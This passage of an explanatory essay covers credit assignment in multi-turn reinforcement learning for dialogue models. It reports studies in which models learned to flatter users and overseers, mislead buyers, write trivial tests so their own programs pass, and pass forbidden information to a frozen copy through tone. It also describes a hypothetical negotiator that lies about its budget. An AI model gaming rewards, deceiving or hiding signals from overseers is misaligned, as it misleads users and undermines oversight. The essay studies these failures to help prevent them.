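| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

Another algorithm, which credited each turn only with its immediate reward, reached 50.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. Much of that model's improvement may therefore have come from rewarding immediate progress. In these emotional-support scenarios, immediate progress may rarely conflict with a good final outcome.

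### An unwelcome truth in the first turn

The two can conflict when a user needs criticism. Suppose again that a user's business plan has a serious flaw. The user's calm and trust both start at 40 out of 100, and the target for both is 80. If the model opens with praise, both rise to 50 and stay there. If it points out the flaw, both fall to 35, then climb to 60 once the model helps fix the plan. The final reward is 0.25 after praise and 0.50 after criticism.

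Half the rollouts in a group open each way. The first turn then receives this credit:

| Method | Praise | Criticism | Opening that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only GRPO | −1.00 | +1.00 | Criticism |
| Immediate change in the user's state | +10 | −5 | Praise |
| EIBench's method | −0.25 | −1.25 | Praise |
| MICA's method | −0.39 | −0.05 | Criticism |

With EIBench's method, the turn rewards after criticism are −0.05 and +0.25, which average 0.10. The first turn is 0.15 below that average, so it loses 15 × 0.15 = 2.25, more than its outcome advantage of +1. The second turn gains 2.25, but that credit reinforces only the helpful follow-up, not the criticism that made it possible. Criticism and praise both end up with negative credit as openings, and praise becomes more common because its credit is less negative.

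The swings in this example are larger than usual. Zhu and colleagues report that a turn reward typically differs from the average by around 0.01, and with differences that small, the final result would usually determine whether a turn is reinforced. The risk is greatest for a reply that badly upsets the user at first, as a hard truth can.

MICA's long-run half protects the criticism here, but it would not always. Suppose praise brings the user 10 points closer to the target at once and nothing afterwards, while criticism first pushes the user 10 points away and then brings 3 points of progress in each of nine later turns. Criticism ends with a total gain of 17 points, compared with 10 for praise. But its first turn would receive about −1.1, compared with +0.7 for praise, because a 10-point drop is large relative to the many small changes that follow.

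Neither study tested such a conflict directly. The closest evidence comes from EIBench's "Defense" scenarios, in which a user pressures the model, which should stay friendly while keeping a boundary. All 15 existing models that Zhu and colleagues tested left the user worse off than at the start. Outcome-only training raised Qwen3-8B's score in these scenarios from −21.4 to −16.0, and the full method raised it to +0.2.

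These scores measure the user's anger and trust, not whether the model kept the boundary, so a model could have learned either to refuse more kindly or to give in. The scenarios set realistic targets that allow for some remaining frustration, but the scoring formula has no separate term for conceding.

### When turn rewards leave the goal unchanged

Developers can add turn rewards without changing which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this for potential-based shaping, which rewards each turn with the change in some number Φ, the potential, calculated from the conversation so far. Without discounting, the extra reward for turn t is

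Φ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ)

When the extra rewards are added up over a whole conversation, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If the developer sets the potential to zero once the conversation has ended, the total is −Φ(h₁). This total is the same for every conversation that starts from the same scenario, so the extra rewards don't favor one way of talking over another.

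If the potential in the business-plan example is the user's calm, opening with praise earns +10, then 0, then −50 when the conversation ends and the potential drops to zero. Opening with criticism earns −5, +25 and −60. Both sequences add up to −40, so the final reward alone determines which opening is better.

If the developer leaves out the last step, praise earns a total of +10 and criticism +20. The extra rewards then favor a good final mood. In MICA this is harmless in itself, because the user's final state is the goal. In a negotiation scored by profit, it would change the goal, and the model might give up money to keep the seller happy.

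The guarantee also requires each turn to receive credit for all the later changes. If the model's opening receives credit only for the immediate change, praise gets +10 and pointing out the flaw gets −5, even though their complete totals are equal. Crediting only the immediate change is safe when the potential accurately forecasts the final reward, as an accurate critic's estimate does, rather than recording the user's current mood. Pointing out the flaw would then raise the potential at once, despite the user's disappointment, because the conversation is now likely to end better.

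Even when the turns' shares add up to the final reward, training can favour one reply over another that leads to the same final reward. The shares calculated by Wang, Chen and colleagues do add up, but PPO credits a turn only with rewards from that turn onwards. Suppose two possible last replies both lead to a final reward of 0.7, and the formula gives the first reply half of it and the second a quarter. Their rewards are 0.35 and 0.175, so training favours the first.

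*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* states that FACA's extra credit is not potential-based shaping. The flawed business plan example shows that EIBench's adjustment can also change which reply training favours, even though the adjustments within each conversation sum to zero.

GRPO creates a further problem when it divides by the standard deviation. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents to do household tasks in a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points. The agent also predicted its next observation, and each step earned 0.1 times the change in the prediction's accuracy, which could add at most 0.1 over a whole attempt.

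If every attempt in a group fails, the small rewards can supply most of the differences between attempts. Multiplying them all by a weight w also multiplies their standard deviation by w, and the weight cancels:

w · (s − mean of s) / (w · standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

Here, s is the unweighted extra reward. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and success ended at 1% or less in all three runs. The agents had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the task. When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as those trained without the prediction reward.

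The 1999 proof would not have covered this experiment in any case, because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions. But the cancellation applies to any small bonus. If every negotiation in a group fails and the developer has added a tiny reward for politeness before normalising, the most polite of the failed negotiations gets a full-sized positive advantage.

The same turn bonus can determine the whole advantage in one group and have almost no influence in another where results are mixed. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of caregiver agents, gives an example where the goal reward has a variance of 4.0 and the turn signal has a variance of 0.3. When training adds them into one score, the turn signal contributes less than 10% of the advantage. FACA avoids this problem by normalising the two signals separately and applying the weight afterwards.

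### Accurate credit for a harmful tactic

Better credit assignment would correct misplaced credit, such as the credit given to the pointless question about the brakes. But if a harmful tactic does raise the final score, accurate credit makes training reinforce it more reliably.

In the earlier example, flattery raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% and the model uses it half the time. Because of noise from the rest of the conversation, GRPO would favour flattery in only about seven in eight batches of 128 conversations. A perfect critic that credits each turn with the change in expected reward would give every flattering opening its average credit of +0.05, so it would favour flattery in every batch that contained both flattering and non-flattering openings.

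Reducing noise matters even more for tactics with small effects. If flattery raised success by only one percentage point, the difference would take about 40,000 conversations, instead of 400, to reach twice its standard error. Training with perfect credit assignment could favour such a weak tactic from the start, while outcome-only training might never reinforce it consistently.

The same applies when a model presses a seller for a lower price. If the false claim "I can go no higher" persuades the seller, a method that identifies the decisive turn will give that claim most of the credit. Honest arguments that work would also receive more reliable credit, so the model could become better at bargaining in general. The tactic that works better with the training partner will become more common.

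### No direct comparison of behaviour

No experiment appears to have kept the final reward fixed, changed only how training divides it among the turns, and measured pressing, conceding or flattery. In the closest studies, the FACA experiments measure completed tasks, while Zhu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measure the user's state or the quality of support. Yu and colleagues measure goals, relationships and secrets, but do not count repeated demands, false claims or undeserved praise.

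Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to the question in the introduction to *SocialRL*, with the example of an agent whose teammate has just refused a favour. The agent can insist, which may damage the relationship, or give up at once, which leaves its goal unmet. Their method, which is unrelated to Hua and colleagues' method of the same name, adds a judge's scores for every turn to the final reward.

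With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, this method achieved 52.3% of its goals, compared with 41.6% for ArCHer, an existing method that learns from final results. Their relationship scores were 35.8 and 29.4. ArCHer also uses a different training algorithm, so the turn scores may not explain the whole difference. The results don't show how often either model insisted or gave up. A model could improve both scores by making better arguments, conceding minor points or flattering its partner.

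Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one negotiator with the same simulator, final reward and number of conversations. Some copies would receive basic GRPO credit, and others would receive credit from a critic or from replayed turns. Researchers would train several copies with each method, then count false claims of finality, repeated demands, concessions and unearned praise in conversations with partners the models had not met in training. If the more accurate credit made a behaviour less common, it had probably spread by chance; if more common, the final reward was probably encouraging it.

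## Judging the conduct of each turn

If a false claim helps the model negotiate a lower price, dividing the reward more accurately among the turns only reinforces the claim more reliably. Process supervision instead has a judge score each turn by whether it was honest, accurate or appropriate, so a turn can lose reward even if it helped the model win.

In the bicycle negotiation, the four rollouts earned 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, an average of 0.35. Suppose only the first contained a lie, and a judge deducts 0.3 for it. If the developer subtracts the deduction from the final reward, the first rollout earns 0.4, the average falls to 0.275, and all six turns in that rollout get an advantage of +0.125. If the developer applies the deduction only to the turn with the lie, that turn still gets +0.125, but the honest remark about the tyres keeps its original +0.35.

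Whether training makes lying rarer depends on how lying affects the reward on average over many negotiations. If the lie lowers the price by $8, it raises the reward by 0.2, so a deduction of 0.3 outweighs the gain if the judge always catches the lie. If the judge catches it only half the time, the average deduction is 0.15, so lying still increases the average reward.

### Right answers from wrong steps

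Researchers first compared outcome and process feedback for language models in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school word problems. For process feedback, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. For outcome feedback, they had the model generate its own solutions, then trained it to imitate those with the right final number.

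The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time with process feedback and 23.5% with outcome feedback. But among solutions with correct answers, 11.4% of those from the process version and 19.8% of those from the outcome version contained a wrong step. In one of these, the model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks in two days after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The step figures are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. Counting only solutions in which both raters found a mistake, the rates were 4.8% for the process version and 7.9% for the outcome version. Counting those in which at least one rater did, they were 18.0% and 31.7%.

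Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for process feedback at OpenAI. They used harder, competition-style problems and collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. A reward model trained on these labels selected a correct solution from many generated ones for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

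Lightman and colleagues attribute the different findings to the amount of feedback. In their smaller, controlled experiments, a little process feedback worked about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, which fits the earlier result. With equal numbers of solutions, process feedback worked better. Their result shows that step labels produce a better judge. They did not use the labels to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it does not show what a model learns from that judge's rewards.

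They attribute the advantage to credit assignment, since step labels show where a mistake is and a wrong final answer shows only that there is one. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so process feedback is largely a more precise version of outcome feedback. Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%).

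They expected this to hold less well elsewhere, since a model may raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. In dialogue, good conduct can conflict with a good result, and when it does, process supervision changes the training objective.

### Why a conversational move is harder to judge

Someone checking a step in a proof needs only the problem and the steps before it. But a judge has to know the buyer's budget to check the claim "I can go no higher", and whether the neighbour exists to check the story about the neighbour's bicycle.

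A message can also mislead without containing a false statement. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, give the example of a customer who asked whether a laptop had a touchscreen. The sales agent praised its "vibrant, responsive panel" and was equally vague about the weight and the battery. A judge that examined each message for deception found none, but the customer ended up wrongly believing that the laptop had a touchscreen, a light body and a long battery life.

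Appropriateness is harder still to define. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated chatbot replies, even with shared criteria. The paper also points out that some habits become a problem only when repeated. Opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless most replies open that way, which a judge that sees only one reply can't detect.

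### Penalising false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by measuring what the listener ends up believing. In their main training task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. Five facts are either true or false, such as whether the house has a garage and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. After each of the seller's messages, a language model estimates which of the five the buyer now believes. The score, called belief misalignment, is

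(false beliefs at the end − false beliefs at the start) / number of seller messages

In one honest conversation, the buyer began with two false beliefs and had none after three messages, which gives a score of −0.67. A seller that created three false beliefs in three messages would score +1.

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with the number of messages a judge model labeled deceptive (0.67). Belief misalignment can also distinguish bluffing from withholding information. If the buyer's limit in a price negotiation were one of the facts, a false claim about it would raise the score, while declining to reveal it would usually leave the other party's beliefs unchanged.

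Although the method tracks the buyer's beliefs turn by turn, the penalty depends only on the difference between the beliefs at the start and the end. It is therefore another final score, which PPO's critic must attribute to the message that misled the buyer. A seller that misleads the buyer and corrects the mistake before the end receives no penalty. The penalty is also divided by the number of messages, so a seller can halve it by spreading three false beliefs over six messages instead of three.

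The researchers describe a reward, given at the end of the conversation, that combines task success with this penalty, but they don't report the penalty's weight. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several algorithms, including PPO and KTO. Williams and colleagues used KTO for their therapy and booking chatbots. The table shows the average results, with both measures rescaled.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
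|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and less deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, less deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The PPO model's misalignment was 77.6% lower than the instruction-tuned model's, the largest reduction. Its label in the results includes only deception, so it may have been trained on the deception penalty alone. The one model labelled with both goals used KTO and had a misalignment of 0.29.

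The 77.6% is a change in a rescaled score, not in the number of lies the model told. Before rescaling, scores in this task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers mapped that range evenly onto 0 to 1, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would score 0.67. Both models would then have left the average buyer better informed than before, and the trained model would have improved the buyer's beliefs more.

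The PPO model earned about a quarter less task reward than the instruction-tuned one, although Abdulhai and colleagues call the loss insignificant. Some loss is expected, because they deliberately chose houses that did not fully match what the buyer wanted, and a well-informed buyer has good reason to skip some visits. But honesty may not explain the whole drop, since the KTO model trained only on task reward also scored 0.40. Imitating a filtered set of conversations reduced misalignment less but kept the task reward at 0.52.

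The method needs a list of relevant facts with known answers, which a developer can supply for a simulated house but rarely for an open conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues note that the score also depends on the listener, because a sceptical listener makes a deceptive speaker look more honest, and one who reads too much into small cues makes an honest speaker look deceptive. The score does not cover repeated demands or undeserved praise unless they change what the listener believes about one of the listed facts.

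### A score for every reply, and new habits

Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model on a broader measure of quality. Their reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences between replies to predict which reply a psychologist would prefer. They compared training on this reward alone with Dynalize, a method that adds penalties as problems appear.

Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 sampled rollouts, with a note of which ones training is reinforcing. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and describes at most one new habit as a penalty. A second model then checks the replies for every habit on the current list. In the single-reply version, the reward is

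reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the reply

The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled rollouts triggers it.

The first experiment trained the model to write one reply to an existing conversation. With the reward model alone, the training score kept rising, but quality in separate tests eventually fell. A judge rated ten-turn conversations with simulated patients on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating with the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 late in training, while the average with Dynalize peaked at 3.92 and held at 3.84.

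Without penalties, about 60% of replies ended up starting with "Okay", and over 90% contained at least one of the habits Dynalize had identified. One client said that having ice cream with their wife after her dentist's appointment had made them smile that day. The model wrote "I love how you framed it" and then asked about "that first date", which the client had never mentioned.

Multi-turn training could have corrected some of this, since the reward model's input would include the model's own earlier replies and it might score repetition lower. In a second experiment, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each one, and training gave all of them the same advantage, based on their average score. Test quality again rose and then fell under the reward model alone, while the training score kept rising.

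With Dynalize, test quality stayed high in the multi-turn experiment. The 13 penalties it generated included one for stacking several questions in a reply, one for "unearned reassurance and praise" and one for inflated praise of the client's insight. Judging every reply can therefore reinforce flattery if the judge scores it highly. Using the same average for all four replies also makes it unclear which ones deserve credit, but that isn't the main problem, because similar habits appeared in the single-reply experiment, where there was no credit to divide between turns.

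Dynalize deducts for each habit once per rollout, no matter how many replies contain it. This leaves a gap in longer conversations, because after one flattering reply, further flattering replies don't increase that penalty.

Retraining the reward model did not solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons in which the preferred reply avoided the known habits. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out comparisons, but the policy learned to exploit it too, mostly through different habits. Filtering had likewise led the booking chatbots to replace one bad habit with another.

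The improvement calls for some caution. The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and judged the main tests, although two other judges also favoured Dynalize. The largest gain was on the criterion for natural, unrepetitive language, which the penalties target directly, but scores on the other four criteria also rose.

The penalties also reflect value judgements that developers would need to review. One discourages the model from qualifying an observation with phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark". This may make replies less wordy, but a counsellor who might have misunderstood a client has good reason to say so.

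### Keeping later rewards away from earlier turns

Even with a good judge for each turn, an early turn can earn credit by making later turns easier to reward. Uesato and colleagues describe how an assistant trained on total user satisfaction could gradually steer its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the reward for each action were only the user's rating of that action, training would not reinforce actions for changing the user's later ratings.

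Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a turn's credit includes the rewards that come after it. Under MONA, a turn's credit is only

immediate reward + overseer's approval

In MONA, the overseer can be a person or another model. Its approval is an estimate of how much a turn improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A critic makes a similar prediction but learns from how conversations ended, while the overseer has to judge whether a turn looks useful without seeing what it led to.

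The researchers tested the method on a two-step programming task in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem well. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed.

Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 in the first step, and the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for thorough tests and 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.9 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by writing easier tests.

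The experiment gave this result over ten runs of each method. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but overly simple tests and received high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model received lower rewards during training but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards, and neither had a judge that could recognise a test as too simple. The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

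MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. In another task, the researchers calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the job and using the copy's score. The trained model learned to pass forbidden information to the copy through the tone of its text. By the same reasoning, turn scores based on the user's next message or on replayed conversations would not count as approval under MONA, however well they divide credit among the turns.

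### What dialogue would lose

Outcome-only training is attractive mainly because a model can find tactics nobody specified, and MONA gives up much of that benefit. The negotiator that learned to buy cologne discovered through failed deals how low it could open. Under MONA, an overseer would have to predict whether an opening offer of $10 or $25 was better, and later deals would not correct the mistake if it predicted wrongly.

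A move with a delayed benefit is reinforced only if the overseer recognises the benefit. A competent overseer would probably approve of telling a user that their business plan has a flaw, even if the user's mood drops at first. But it might not see the value of an odd question that happens to reveal what a seller cares about. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point with a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and they expect MONA would rarely, if ever, find one like it.

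Developers can reduce this loss by passing credit back a few turns instead of none. In a small grid game, longer horizons improved performance but also made the agent more likely to cheat. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the same game to test approval from a learned model. With ideal approval, the original MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The best agent with a learned overseer also never cheated but did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the failures to insufficient training, which is plausible because this agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The result therefore shows little about how much a learned overseer would reduce performance in practice.

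In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for future models whose strategies people might not be able to understand.

### Flattering the overseer

MONA would stop a user's final rating from reinforcing praise in the first turn. The last turn would still receive that rating directly, so the model could learn to flatter there, and the habit could spread to earlier turns through the shared parameters. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy within a single reply.

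Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA model has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action, for example by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well. If the overseer is the user, a compliment can raise the approval immediately, and its effect is less noisy than it would be on a rating at the end of the conversation.

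A separate overseer has no personal reason to enjoy the compliment, but it may still rate a warm reply as a skilful one. The single-reply counselling experiment comes close to testing this. Training scored each reply based on expert preferences, with no later reward, and the model still learned to tell clients that they had made important realisations before they had said so.

Charm sways an overseer less when the question is narrower. For example, an overseer that knows the buyer's budget can check whether "I can go no higher" is true, whatever the tone. The tutoring gates worked in a similar way, although tutors still handed over some solutions.

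Farquhar and colleagues also suggest letting the model explain its action before the overseer decides. An explanation could help the overseer see why a blunt criticism will be useful later. They warn that explanations also make manipulation of the overseer more likely, since the model can learn to write ones that win approval for a poor action.
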